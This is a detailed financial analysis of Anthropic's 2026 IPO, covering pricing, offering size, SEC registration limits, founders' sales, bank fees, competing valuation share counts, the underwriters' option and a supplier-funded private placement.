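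The banks also turned away institutions in mainland China and Hong Kong, according to a Bloomberg report of 13 November that Dina relays. Some sources attributed this partly to ITAR, the US rules on trade in defence technology. Some of the rejected investors looked for other ways to invest, including through a trust in the British Virgin Islands. It is unclear whether the reported multiples included the rejected investors' orders. If so, the totals counted demand that the banks did not intend to meet.

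### The shares set aside for individuals

Individuals usually get 5% to 10% of a large technology IPO, according to *Anthropic IPO opens retail access to AI at scale* (Randall, 2026). Anthropic planned to give them 15% to 20%, as Bloomberg first reported on 28 October, citing unnamed people. The S-1 published two days earlier had said only that the banks might reserve shares for their online brokerage customers, as *Anthropic weighs up to 20% of IPO for retail* (Dina, 2026) notes. By the day of pricing, the usual description was "up to 20%", the wording used in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Ehsan and Revell, 2026).

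JPMorgan led the sale to individuals in the United States and Citigroup coordinated it abroad. Brokers in Europe, Australia and Japan also took applications. On 13 November Amodei was due to appear with JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, in a livestream for prospective investors.

SpaceX had set the precedent in June, but accounts differ on what share of the offering went to individuals. Randall says 30%. Dina, citing Business Insider, says SpaceX first planned on 30% and then set aside about 20%. Dina's version would explain where the 30% came from, and would mean that Anthropic's maximum was about the same as SpaceX's. Rebecca Kacaba, who runs the online fundraising platform DealMaker, took 30% as the ceiling and told Randall that 15% to 20% might become the new minimum for large IPOs, a change that would benefit her company.

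Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, told Business Insider that individual investors are "less sensitive to price" than institutions, so banks with many individual orders can charge more than institutions alone would pay. Individuals behave much like investors who set no price limit. As the price rose from $78 to $83, their $100 billion of orders may have held up better than the institutions' orders, which were four times as large.

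At the 20% maximum, individuals would have received about 196 million shares of the base offering, worth $16.3 billion, or roughly a sixth of what they ordered. At 15%, they would have received $12.2 billion of stock, or about an eighth. The allotment was generous by the standards of earlier IPOs, but individuals placed about a fifth of all orders by value, so even the maximum would have filled only the same proportion of their orders as institutions had filled on average.

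The reported "up to 20%" was a limit, so individuals may have received less. The most specific account of what happened to their orders comes from Steven Quirk, chief brokerage officer at Robinhood, a broker popular with small investors. He said that demand from individuals far exceeded the shares available to them, but that Robinhood had received a decent allotment and every customer who wanted Anthropic stock got at least one share. A customer who asked for a hundred shares could therefore have received only one, worth $83.

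## Why the price became $83 and the size 980 million shares

Anthropic settled the final terms of its IPO between the afternoon of Tuesday 17 November, when its order book was due to close, and the following evening. It charged $5 more than the top of its price range and sold 155 million more shares than it had advertised. The added shares brought in about three-quarters of the extra money, and their number seems to have been almost exactly the maximum that US rules allow a company to add on the day it sets its price.

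### The last two days

The amendment Anthropic filed on Tuesday still had the $70 to $78 range. However, according to *Anthropic IPO set to price at the top of its range* (Dina, 2026), people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that investors should expect a price at the top of the range or above it, and several sources told CNBC that it would probably be above. Both outlets reported that the banks would stop taking orders at 4 p.m. New York time that day.

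This kind of guidance lets the banks test demand shortly before they recommend a price. A fund with a limit of $78 has to raise it or risk getting nothing, and the banks can see which funds do. The largest investors matter most. Bloomberg reported several orders of $10 billion or more. A $10 billion order, filled in full at $83, would have taken about 120 million shares, or 12% of the final base offering.

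On Wednesday morning, CNBC reported that Anthropic was considering selling more shares at a price well above $80. According to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly weighs bigger IPO above $80 a share*, CNBC's sources, who also gave the figure of about $500 billion in orders, said that all the details could still change and that the company would decide that afternoon. The final price of $83 was only $3 above $80, so Anthropic may have considered a higher price and decided against it, or the sources may have been imprecise.

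Bloomberg was the first to report the $83 price, again citing unnamed people. Reporters knew then that the company had sold extra shares, but not how many. *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn* (Dina, 2026) therefore put the proceeds at at least $68 billion, or $83 times the original 825 million shares. Anthropic announced the full terms later that evening, which put the proceeds almost $13 billion higher.

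The announcement gives no reasons for the terms, and the press reports from those two days describe what Anthropic was considering but not why. Its motives have to be inferred from the terms.

### The old terms and the new

Anthropic published the original terms on 10 November, when the roadshow began, and the final ones on 18 November. The dollar amounts below are calculated from those announcements, before fees, using the top of the range for the original terms.

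| | 10 November | 18 November | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Price per share | $70 to $78 | $83 | 6.4% above the top |
| New shares | 801,351,354 | 956,351,354 | +19.3% |
| Selling stockholders' shares | 23,648,646 | 23,648,646 | none |
| Base offering | 825,000,000 | 980,000,000 | +18.8% |
| Underwriters' option | 123,750,000 | 147,000,000 | +18.8% |
| Value of the base offering | $64.35 billion | $81.34 billion | +26.4% |
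| Anthropic's part | $62.51 billion | $79.38 billion | +27.0% |
| Selling stockholders' part | $1.84 billion | $1.96 billion | +6.4% |

Anthropic issued all 155 million added shares itself, so it received the money from them. The selling stockholders gained only from the higher price, which brought them about $118 million more than the top of the range would have.

The base offering was worth $16.99 billion more than the original maximum. That increase divides into two parts:

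825 million original shares × $5 = $4.125 billion

155 million added shares × $83 = $12.865 billion

This split values the added shares at the full $83, including the $5 price increase. If the increase is instead applied to all 980 million shares, it accounts for $4.9 billion and the added shares for $12.09 billion. The added shares contribute 76% of the total under the first method and 71% under the second.

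News reports sometimes confuse the size of the IPO with the amount Anthropic raised. *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026) says the larger offering raised $81 billion for the company, but that total includes the selling stockholders' $1.96 billion. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) gives the company's proceeds as about $79.4 billion.

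### A higher price or more shares

Anthropic could have reached the same total with many combinations of price and size.

| Offer price | Shares needed to raise $81.34 billion |
| --- | --- |
| $78 | 1,043 million |
| $83 | 980 million |
| $90 | 904 million |
| $98.59 | 825 million |

With the original number of shares, the company would have had to charge $98.59 a share, which is above the stock's first-day closing price. With the original top price, it would have had to sell 218 million extra shares.

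For existing stockholders, these combinations differ in dilution, or how much smaller a part of the company each of their shares represents. Dilution costs them money only if the new shares sell for less than they are worth. Suppose a company has 100 shares worth $100 each and sells some new ones at a discount.

| New shares sold | Price | Cash raised | Value of every share afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
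| 10 | $80 | $800 | $98.18 |
| 20 | $80 | $1,600 | $96.67 |
| 10 | $90 | $900 | $99.09 |

At $80, selling 20 shares instead of 10 doubles the cash raised but costs the existing holders another $1.51 a share. Selling 10 shares at $90 instead of $80 raises slightly more cash and halves the holders' loss. At $100 they would lose nothing, however many shares the company sold. Existing holders who think the offer price is too low should therefore put raising the price ahead of selling more shares.

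Reuters' valuation of the original terms implies about 13 billion shares outstanding, so the extra 155 million reduced other shareholders' stakes by a little over 1%. A holder with 1% of the company would have ended up with about 0.99%. The founders' control was unaffected because it comes from their Class F share. Anthropic was also selling about $26 billion of stock in the private placement at the offer price, and raising that amount took 20 million fewer shares at $83 than at $78.

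A higher price carries other risks. Unlike a bigger offering at the same price, it drives away investors whose limits are below it. Will Hobbs, chief investment officer at the British wealth manager Brooks Macdonald, told Krudy that the valuation at $83 was "too rich for our tastes". A high price also makes the shares more likely to fall below the offer price soon after trading begins, leaving the banks' clients with losses. That was a real danger in November. The Nasdaq 100, an index of large Nasdaq-listed companies, had fallen 13% from its peak in early October, according to a Financial Times report that Dina cites.

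Raising the price and enlarging the offering both tend to limit the first-day rise. A higher offer price leaves less of the gain for buyers in the offering. A larger offering fills more orders, so fewer investors have to buy on the exchange, and it makes more shares available to trade. The larger size probably had a modest effect in Anthropic's case, because the base offering grew only from about 6.3% of the shares outstanding to about 7.4%, which left most of the stock with holders who had not sold any.

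Anthropic most plausibly added so many shares because it needed cash to meet its computing commitments. The modest price increase looks more like caution about the market. That caution was expensive in hindsight. *Anthropic just set an IPO record nobody's bragging about* (Tully, 2026) cites an estimate by the IPO expert Jay Ritter that Anthropic had forgone roughly $20 billion.

### The 20% limit on a same-day increase

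A registration statement covers a limited amount of stock. Its fee table lists that amount and the highest total price expected for it. The SEC bases its filing fee on that total.

SEC Rule 430A lets a registration statement take effect with the price still blank, and the company fills it in afterwards in the final prospectus. The price can be outside the advertised range, provided the resulting change in the offering's total value is no more than 20% of the maximum offering value in the fee table. Anthropic's extra $5 a share was well within this limit.

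Rule 462(b) lets a company add shares to an offering by filing a short second registration statement, which takes effect immediately, without another SEC review. The company has to file it before the banks send investors confirmations of their purchases. The total price of the added shares can be no more than 20% of the maximum total in the first statement's fee table. Anthropic said when the IPO closed that it had used this rule on 18 November.

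Only additional shares count towards the 20% limit, because a company that registers a specific number of shares does not have to register them again when their price goes up. The 26.4% rise in the value of the base offering therefore does not show that Anthropic exceeded the limit. The calculation also has to include the underwriters' option, because those shares need registering too.

| Step | Amount |
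| --- | --- |
| Original shares, including the option | 948.75 million |
| Their value at $78 | $74.0025 billion |
| 20% of that value | $14.8005 billion |
| Added shares, including the larger option | 178.25 million |
| Their value at $83 | $14.79475 billion |

On these figures, Anthropic was $5.75 million under the limit, enough for about 69,000 more shares. If it had rounded the base offering up to 981 million shares, it would have broken the rule.

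The calculation assumes that Anthropic's fee table covered the shares in the 10 November terms, including the option, at $78 each. If Anthropic had registered more stock in advance, the limit would have been higher. If it had registered a total dollar amount instead of a number of shares, the price increase would have counted toward the limit too, and the final terms would have been about $4.7 billion over it. Still, the added shares came within 0.04% of the limit, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. Anthropic most likely chose $83 first and then added as many shares as the rule allowed at that price, rounded down to the nearest million.

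If so, the size of the offering is weaker evidence about the order book than it first appears. The banks may have thought they could sell 1.1 or 1.2 billion shares at $83 but had no quick way to register them. Anthropic could have increased the offering earlier by amending its main registration statement before it took effect. Companies often do this during a roadshow, but Anthropic would have had to show investors revised terms while orders were still coming in. Tuesday's amendment did not increase the offering, perhaps because Anthropic had not yet decided how much to sell.

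The price is more informative, because Anthropic and its banks chose $83 when, on the same assumptions, Rule 430A would have allowed up to $93.60.

### What the founders sold

The only selling stockholders were Anthropic's seven co-founders. Each sold 3,378,378 shares, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026), which cites the final prospectus. That makes 23,648,646 shares in total, which matches the figure in Anthropic's announcement.

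At $83 a share, each founder sold $280.4 million of stock. *Anthropic 七名联合创始人拟在 IPO 中各套现 2.5 亿美元* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, lists the sellers as Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah.

Each founder evidently decided to sell $250 million of stock, which came to 3,378,378 shares at $74, the midpoint of the price range. They did not change the number of shares when the price rose, so each received about $30 million more than planned. They also sold no additional shares when the offering was enlarged, so their portion of the base offering fell from 2.9% to 2.4%.

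Anthropic disclosed the founders' planned sales on 10 November and set their price on the 18th, before the stock began trading, so the sales were not a response to its later fall. Novaknown cites the Amodeis' SEC filings, which show that they sold their shares to the underwriters at the offer price. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Founders Are Cashing Out While the Stock Tanks*, describes the founders as "already cashing out" but concedes that their motives are impossible to determine.

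Novaknown itself complains that excitement about the IPO raised the founders' price, while most of the public had to buy later at a higher one. That is true, although Anthropic also sold at $83, and the founders could not have known that the stock would later drop below that price. Each founder sold only about 1.4% of their stock and kept roughly 237 million shares or slightly more, worth close to $20 billion at the offer price.

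### The banks' fee

The underwriters' fee was $0.56122 per share in the base offering, or just under $550 million, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and SpaceX IPOs Generate About $1.05 Billion in Fees* (2026), which takes the figures from the final prospectus. Anthropic paid $536.7 million of this and the founders paid $13.3 million, about $1.9 million each.

The fee was 0.68% of the offer price. SpaceX had paid 0.67% in June, while banks can charge as much as 7% on smaller IPOs. At 7%, the fee on Anthropic's base offering would have been $5.7 billion.

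Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley each underwrote 20.5% of the shares and earned about $113 million (Chittum, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO nets Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley $113 million apiece*). JPMorgan and Citigroup underwrote 10% each and earned an estimated $55 million apiece, while Bank of America underwrote 3% and earned about $16.5 million. The other 17 banks shared the remaining 36% and earned an average of less than $12 million each. According to a Reuters report that EconoTimes cites, the banks learned their allocations only shortly before pricing.

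Chittum also writes that the fees could exceed the $550.2 million that banks earned on Visa's 2008 IPO if the underwriters used their option. They did use it, but EconoTimes reports that, under the prospectus, the banks earn no fee on the option shares. If so, Anthropic's banks earned about $200,000 less than Visa's.

The banks' $550 million fee was probably a lump sum rather than a percentage of the price, because it works out to an uneven $0.56122 a share. If the fee was agreed before the last evening, the banks earned nothing extra for the higher price or the added shares, even though they had to find buyers for another $17 billion of stock. After the fee, but before legal, accounting and other expenses, Anthropic kept about $78.8 billion from the base offering.

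## What $83 a share said the company was worth

Oreskovic reported on 18 November that the offer price of $83 a share valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion. Multiplying that price by the number of shares in Anthropic's filing gives about $1.1 trillion. The valuations differ because they are based on different share counts.

The cover of the preliminary prospectus gave no valuation, so each news outlet had to choose which shares to count. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *How to Read an AI Headline*, found valuations from $968 billion to $1.405 trillion in headlines about the 10 November price range. The low figure matches the number of shares outstanding multiplied by $74, the midpoint of the range. The high figure requires about 18 billion shares at $78 each.

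Investors in the IPO bought only a small part of the company, and these valuations assume that each of the other shares was worth the price those investors paid.

### Shares outstanding

Shares outstanding are those that already exist. The filing of 10 November expected 13,086,672,593 of them after the IPO, according to Bot Mutiny. Anthropic then added 155 million new shares on the day of pricing:

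13,086,672,593 + 155,000,000 = 13,241,672,593 shares

13,241,672,593 × $83 ≈ $1.10 trillion

The 23.6 million shares that the selling stockholders sold make no difference to this total, because they existed before the sale.

Bot Mutiny could not confirm whether the count included the $26 billion of stock sold separately to seven technology companies in the private placement. Singh writes in *Is Anthropic Worth $1 Trillion—or $1.3 Trillion?* that it did, so adding those shares again would count them twice. But the number of those shares depended on the offer price. Preliminary prospectuses usually assume the midpoint of the range, which was $74, and at that price $26 billion buys 351 million shares. At $83 it bought 313 million, as Anthropic announced when the sale closed. If the filing followed the usual practice, its count was about 38 million shares too high, which adds roughly $3 billion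 to the valuation.

The underwriters' option raises the share count. A prospectus normally counts shares as if the underwriters will not use their option, but Anthropic's underwriters bought all 147 million shares it covered, worth about $12 billion at the offer price. With both corrections, Anthropic had about 13.35 billion shares outstanding, worth $1.11 trillion.

The count also mixes several classes of stock. Class A shares, which the public bought, and Class N shares, which went to the seven companies, have the same rights except for voting and conversion, according to Anthropic's filing of 17 November. Valuing both at $83 is reasonable, especially as the founders' majority gives Class A votes little influence. Singh writes that the count also includes special classes, but does not say how many of those shares it contains. They carry votes but no economic rights, so they should add nothing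 to a valuation.

### Adding options and stock awards

Anthropic's employees also hold claims on shares that do not exist yet. A stock option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price. A restricted stock unit (RSU) is a promise of a share once the employee has worked at the company long enough or met some other condition. Bot Mutiny lists the claims that the filing left out of its 13.09 billion shares:

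| Claim | Shares |
| --- | --- |
| Options | 1,774,342,693 |
| RSUs | 1,026,660,010 |
| RSUs granted after 30 September | 47,041,287 |
| Total | 2,848,043,990 |

Adding these to the 13.24 billion shares outstanding gives a fully diluted count of 16.09 billion and a valuation of $1.34 trillion at the offer price.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) calculates from the final prospectus that the first two rows alone come to $232.5 billion at $83 a share. It divides this by about 5,300 employees to get an average of $43.9 million each. A typical employee probably has much less, because early employees hold far more than recent ones and some of the awards may belong to people who have left.

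The fully diluted count includes every award as if it were certain to become a share. Employees who leave early usually lose their unvested awards, so some of these shares will probably never be issued.

### Allowing for the exercise price

Counting each option as a full share also overstates the valuation, because the holder has to pay to exercise it. The treasury stock method corrects for this by assuming that all holders exercise their options and that the company uses the proceeds to buy back shares at the market price. The share count then includes only the new shares in excess of those bought back.

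Suppose a company has 100 shares worth $10 each, and its employees hold options to buy another 20 at $4.

| Step | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Holders pay 20 × $4 | $80 |
| The company buys back $80 ÷ $10 | 8 shares |
| New shares that remain, 20 − 8 | 12 shares |
| Diluted count, 100 + 12 | 112 shares |
| Valuation, 112 × $10 | $1,120 |

Counting all 20 options as full shares would give $1,200, which is $80 too high because the holders still have to pay that amount. The method leaves out options with an exercise price above the market price, since nobody would use them.

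The correction lowers Anthropic's fully diluted valuation by only 0.4%, from $1.335 trillion to $1.330 trillion. Employees' options had an average exercise price of $2.91, according to *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026), so exercising all of them would bring the company about $5.2 billion, enough to buy back 62 million shares at $83. With an average exercise price of $40, the valuation would have fallen by $71 billion.

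### The unexplained 1.86 billion shares

Even the full count of options and awards does not reach the valuation in most headlines. Some reports gave it more exactly as $1.49 trillion:

$1.49 trillion ÷ $83 ≈ 17.95 billion shares

This is about 1.86 billion shares more than the fully diluted count of 16.09 billion. The extra shares are worth about $154 billion at the offer price, and their source is unexplained.

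The larger offering did not create the gap. Parekh and others had valued the company at $1.26 trillion to $1.4 trillion at the original price range, which already required about 18 billion shares. Late employee awards are also an unlikely cause, because the final prospectus repeats the 10 November figures for options and for the main block of RSUs. The private placement and the underwriters' option are too small to explain the gap. Even if the filing's count had left out both, they would add only 460 million shares, a quarter of what is missing.

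Singh writes that the higher valuation includes "other securities that could eventually become shares", but doesn't name them. The newsletter EquityList says such securities usually include convertible notes, warrants (options that a company sells or gives to investors) and the pool of stock available for employee awards.

Anthropic had convertible notes whose value had risen by about $94 billion in the first nine months of 2026. If the lenders still held them after the IPO, the notes could account for much of the missing $154 billion. If the lenders had exchanged them for shares, those shares would already be included in the 13.09 billion. The award pool is the other strong candidate, because companies often set aside a large block of stock for awards they have not yet granted. Counting that stock would make the valuation rather generous, since nobody has a claim on it yet.

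The company's valuation at $83 a share is probably in the filing. Cape Fear Advisors concluded that the filing supported every headline figure, including $1.405 trillion. Bot Mutiny took its list from the offering summary without reading the whole document.

### The same counts on the first day

The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $97.17. The valuations below are in trillions of dollars.

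| Shares counted | Offer, $83 | Open, $111.50 | Close, $97.17 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 13.24 billion: outstanding, with the 155 million added shares | 1.10 | 1.48 | 1.29 |
| 13.35 billion: also corrected for the option and the placement | 1.11 | 1.49 | 1.30 |
| 16.09 billion: outstanding, plus options and awards | 1.34 | 1.79 | 1.56 |
| About 18 billion: the count behind most headlines | 1.49 | 2.01 | 1.75 |

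The best-known figures all come from the bottom row. Slashdot's *Anthropic Tops $2 Trillion Market Cap After IPO Debut* (2026), which relays a CNBC report, says the opening price briefly took the company above $2 trillion. The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) puts its value at the close at about $1.75 trillion.

Valuations of just over $1.3 trillion at the close are based only on shares outstanding. Adding the 147 million option shares to 13.24 billion shares, without correcting for the placement, gives a value of $1.301 trillion at the closing price. "Just over $1.3 trillion" could also describe the fully diluted valuation at the offer price, which was $1.34 trillion.

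Cameron uses both kinds of share count in one sentence, giving a valuation of over $2 trillion early in the day and $1.27 trillion at the close. The shares closed only 13% below their opening price, but a reader comparing the two valuations would conclude that Anthropic had lost more than a third of its value in an afternoon. The $1.27 trillion is the closing price multiplied by the 13.09 billion shares in the 10 November filing, so it also leaves out the 155 million shares that Anthropic added later.

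### Choosing a count

Published market values normally use shares outstanding, so that count is the better basis for comparing Anthropic with other listed companies. Slashdot reported that the $2 trillion valuation made Anthropic one of the most valuable companies in the world. Based on shares outstanding, it was worth about $1.5 trillion at the open. A ranking that uses 18 billion shares for Anthropic but shares outstanding for other companies favours Anthropic.

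Oreskovic ranks Anthropic's IPO second by valuation, behind SpaceX's at $1.77 trillion, but doesn't give a share count for either company. Anthropic ranks below SpaceX whether it is valued at $1.10 trillion or $1.49 trillion. The gap is about $670 billion or about $280 billion, depending on which measure SpaceX's figure uses.

The fully diluted count is more useful to an investor deciding whether $83 was a fair price, because the people who hold options and awards will eventually share in the profits. Private investors usually negotiate on a fully diluted basis for the same reason. In an example from EquityList, a start-up with 8 million shares and an option pool of 2 million sells 2.5 million new shares to an investor, who then owns 23.8% of the issued shares but 20% once the pool is included. In Anthropic's IPO, the 980 million shares in the base offering were 7.4% of the shares outstanding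 but 6.1% of the fully diluted count.

The $965 billion valuation from May's private funding round is therefore best compared with a fully diluted figure. The May valuation is post-money, so it includes the money raised in that round. The November valuations likewise include about $105 billion from the new shares in the base offering and the private placement. Subtracting that $105 billion from a November valuation before comparing it with the $965 billion shows how much the price of the existing company had changed since May.

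| Shares counted | Valuation at $83 | Without the new money | Change from $965 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 13.24 billion | $1.10 trillion | $0.99 trillion | +3% |
| 16.09 billion | $1.34 trillion | $1.23 trillion | +27% |
| About 18 billion | $1.49 trillion | $1.38 trillion | +43% |

The 3% gain is misleading because it almost certainly compares a November valuation based on shares outstanding with a May valuation based on a fully diluted count. It is harder to choose between the other two figures without knowing which shares the private investors counted.

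The price per share offers a check. Investors in the May round paid $589.01 a share, according to Forge, a marketplace for shares in private companies. Dividing $965 billion by that price gives about 1.64 billion shares, far fewer than existed in November. Anthropic must therefore have split its stock in between, replacing each old share with several new ones. Forge's figures do not give the ratio, but a ten-for-one split fits best. It would turn the 1.64 billion shares into 16.4 billion, and the shares planned for the IPO and the private placement on 10 November would bring the total to about 17.5 billion. Awards granted since May could account for much of the difference between that total and 18 billion.

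A nine-for-one split would allow for only about 37 million additional shares since May, but Anthropic granted 47 million RSUs after September alone. Nine is also an unusual ratio, although it would match Bot Mutiny's narrower list almost exactly. If the split was ten for one, the private investors paid the equivalent of $58.90 a share, and less than six months later IPO buyers paid 41% more.

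## The underwriters' option and the $26 billion private placement

Anthropic sold 980 million shares in its base offering at $83 each. At the same price, the underwriters used their option to buy another 147 million shares for $12.2 billion, and seven technology companies bought $26 billion of non-voting stock in a private placement. Both additional sales closed on 20 November and brought the total raised to $119.5 billion. By using the option so early, the banks gave up their cheapest means of supporting the share price. The placement raised concern that Anthropic's suppliers were funding its purchases from them.

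### How the option works

Banks usually sell investors more shares than the base offering contains, a practice known as over-allotment. If they sell 1,127 million shares and the sellers deliver only 980 million, the banks still owe investors 147 million. The option lets them buy up to that number from the company at the offer price, in this case within 30 days. Anthropic's option was 15% of the base offering, the most US industry rules allow. Bankers call this kind of option a "greenshoe", after the shoe manufacturer that first agreed to one.

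The banks can also buy the missing shares on the exchange, and they choose whichever source is cheaper. In both cases below, investors have already paid them 147 million × $83, or $12.20 billion. The first case uses the first day's closing price, and the second uses a hypothetical fall to $75.

| | Price rises to $97.17 | Price falls to $75 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cheaper source | Anthropic, at $83 | The exchange, at $75 |
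| Cost of 147 million shares | $12.20 billion | $11.03 billion |
| Banks' gain before fees | None | $1.18 billion |
| Anthropic's extra proceeds | $12.20 billion | None |
| Shares sold in the IPO, in total | 1,127 million | 980 million |

The option saves the banks from a large loss if the price rises. Buying 147 million shares on the exchange at $97.17 would have cost them $2.08 billion more than they had collected.

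If the price falls, the underwriters let the option lapse and buy the shares on the exchange, which adds demand while other investors are selling. They keep $147 million for every dollar that their average purchase price is below $83. In practice they would probably start buying just under $83 to support the price, and would gain much less than in the table. They can also buy some of the shares on the exchange and the rest from the company.

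Anthropic let the banks use the option only to cover shares they sold beyond the base offering. They sold those extra shares at $83 too, so when the stock rose, the gain went to the investors who bought them rather than to the banks.

### Why the early exercise mattered

Anthropic announced on the morning of 20 November that the banks had exercised the option in full after one day of trading. They could have waited until the middle of December. Waiting would have let them buy the shares on the exchange instead, but they would probably have had to borrow shares in the meantime to deliver to investors. The stock had closed at $97.17 and would have had to fall by almost 15% before buying on the exchange became cheaper than exercising the option.

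The early exercise brought Anthropic $12.2 billion that it would not have received if the banks had bought shares on the exchange instead. The banks earned no fee on the option shares, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Anthropic's Record IPO Came With Four-Banker Teams* (Faisal, 2026). At the base offering's rate, the fee would have been about $82 million.

Once the banks had Anthropic's 147 million shares, they no longer needed to buy any on the exchange. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the stock traded back near $83 that same day before closing at $88.91. It later fell below the offer price. The banks could still bid for shares at or below $83, but they would have been adding to their own holdings and would have lost money if the price kept falling. If they had sold more than 1,127 million shares at the start, however, they would have had to buy the excess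 on the exchange at any price, since the option did not cover it.

### What the seven companies bought

The final prospectus lists what each company paid and received, as Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Adding it Up*, reports.

| Buyer | Amount | Class N shares | Connection to Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | $10.0 billion | 120,481,927 | Supplies AI chips and cloud computing |
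| Nvidia | $10.0 billion | 120,481,927 | Supplies AI chips |
| AMD | $2.5 billion | 30,120,481 | Supplies AI chips |
| Broadcom | $1.0 billion | 12,048,192 | Leases it computing equipment |
| Micron | $1.0 billion | 12,048,192 | Makes memory for AI chips |
| Microsoft | $1.0 billion | 12,048,192 | Supplies cloud computing |
| TSMC Partners | $0.5 billion | 6,024,096 | Belongs to TSMC, which manufactures AI chips |
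| Total | $26.0 billion | 313,253,007 | |

These Class N shares came to 2.37% of the company. They have the same claim on profits as the Class A shares sold to the public, but no vote except where the law requires one. A Class N share generally becomes a Class A share when its owner sells it to an unaffiliated buyer, which gives the buyer a vote.

The seven companies did not sign lock-up agreements, which stop most existing holders from selling for a set period. But their shares are "restricted securities" because Anthropic did not register the sale with the SEC. Under the SEC's usual rules, the companies have to hold such shares for about six months before reselling them freely on the exchange, though they can sell privately sooner. For ordinary trading, the restriction therefore works much like a 180-day lock-up.

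Each company committed separately, and none had to cover the shortfall if another failed to pay. The placement depended on the IPO going ahead, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Names Seven Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion Placement* (2026), but the IPO did not depend on the placement. Anthropic paid the banks no fee on the placement, which saved about $176 million compared with selling the same number of shares in the base offering.

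### Fixed dollars and fixed shares

The seven companies agreed to spend a set number of dollars at whatever price the IPO produced. Dividing the same sum by a higher price gives fewer shares:

$10 billion ÷ $74 ≈ 135.1 million shares

$10 billion ÷ $83 ≈ 120.5 million shares

By contrast, Amazon, which was not part of the placement, held convertible notes with $6.2 billion of principal that convert into a fixed 1.84 billion Class N shares, or about $3.37 a share. A higher offer price made those shares worth more without changing their number.

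| Offer price | Shares bought with $26 billion | Value of Amazon's 1.84 billion shares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $70 | 371.4 million | $128.8 billion |
| $74 | 351.4 million | $136.2 billion |
| $78 | 333.3 million | $143.6 billion |
| $83 | 313.3 million | $152.8 billion |

Amazon's notes also account for most of the gap between the 16.09 billion shares in the narrower fully diluted count and the roughly 18 billion used in headlines. Because of a 12% ownership cap, only some of the notes converted at the IPO, into 293 million shares. The rest can convert later into another 1.55 billion. Cape Fear Advisors counts every possible share in the final prospectus and gets 18.14 billion, worth about $1.51 trillion at $83 each. That total also includes smaller items, such as stock owed for matching employees' donations.

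### Were suppliers financing their own sales?

Nigel Green, chief executive of the financial advisory firm deVere Group, argued against this kind of funding in October, before Anthropic published the placement's terms. Nvidia invests in AI developers, the developers buy Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia records the money as revenue. Gibson (2026), in *Anthropic’s $2trn IPO puts AI’s circular money machine on trial*, quotes him as saying nobody knows how much of the demand is "the same dollars doing laps". Green compares this to the telecoms boom around 2000, when equipment makers lent heavily to their customers and kept selling until the customers ran out of money. He also cites a Bank of England warning that "circular arrangements" in AI financing could make losses worse if expectations are not met.

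In the case of the placement, the objection is that Anthropic can spend the $26 billion on products from the companies that provided it. The money could cover more than a third of the commitments due in the twelve months after September.

The link between investment and sales is much closer for some buyers than for others. Broadcom invested $1 billion, while its lease with Anthropic is worth about $125.2 billion in rent over five years. Microsoft also invested $1 billion, and Anthropic owes it at least $47.2 billion through June 2033. Both investments are too small to fund much of the revenue these companies get from Anthropic. AMD fits Green's description better because its investment is tied directly to its sales. In July it agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic stock as Anthropic took delivery of its chips and put them to use.

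Green's criticism applies better to Broadcom's lending than to its share purchase, because the lending is much closer to the telecoms loans Green had in mind. Broadcom has offered notes of up to $42 billion, equivalent to about a third of the rent, to help Anthropic pay it. The notes carry 9% interest that accumulates instead of requiring cash payments, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Unlike a loan, money raised by selling shares does not have to be repaid. The placement therefore makes Anthropic somewhat less likely to default on its suppliers, although they would lose both their investments and a major customer if it failed.

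The case for the placement is that Anthropic got cash immediately and on good terms. The companies paid the same price as the public and received no general voting rights. Much of the money had previously been conditional. Google's $10 billion reduced the further financing available under an existing agreement from $20 billion to $10 billion, and $2.5 billion counted towards AMD's July commitment. Zinner points out that Anthropic no longer has to meet the conditions attached to that $12.5 billion, but cannot draw on it again.

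The placement may have added less new funding than its size suggests. In 2025, Nvidia disclosed an agreement to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors infers that the November purchase fulfilled that agreement, though Nvidia has not confirmed this. If the inference is right, only the remaining $3.5 billion was a new commitment.

This history weakens the charge that the suppliers stepped in to rescue the IPO. The placement could not have rescued it, because it would not have happened if the IPO had failed. But it did help Anthropic sell more stock. Raising another $26 billion from the public at $83 would have meant enlarging the base offering by almost a third during a bad month for AI stocks. The purchases are also weak evidence that $83 was a fair price, because the seven companies had agreed to pay whatever price other investors accepted, and at least two of them were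 fulfilling earlier promises.

### Reconciling the totals

News reports give several figures for the money raised, depending on which sales they include.

| Sale | Amount | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base offering | $81.34 billion | $81.34 billion |
| Underwriters' option | $12.20 billion | $93.54 billion |
| Private placement | $26.00 billion | $119.54 billion |

A total of about $107 billion also appears in some accounts. It combines the base offering and the placement but leaves out the option.

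Of the $119.5 billion, Anthropic kept $117.04 billion after subtracting $1.96 billion for the founders' shares and $0.54 billion for its part of the banks' fee. This agrees with the company's estimate of about $117 billion after expenses. Anthropic planned to spend the IPO proceeds on operating expenses, computing infrastructure and hiring, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Sets IPO Price Range at $70 to $78 as Roadshow Begins* (2026).

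### The comparison with SpaceX

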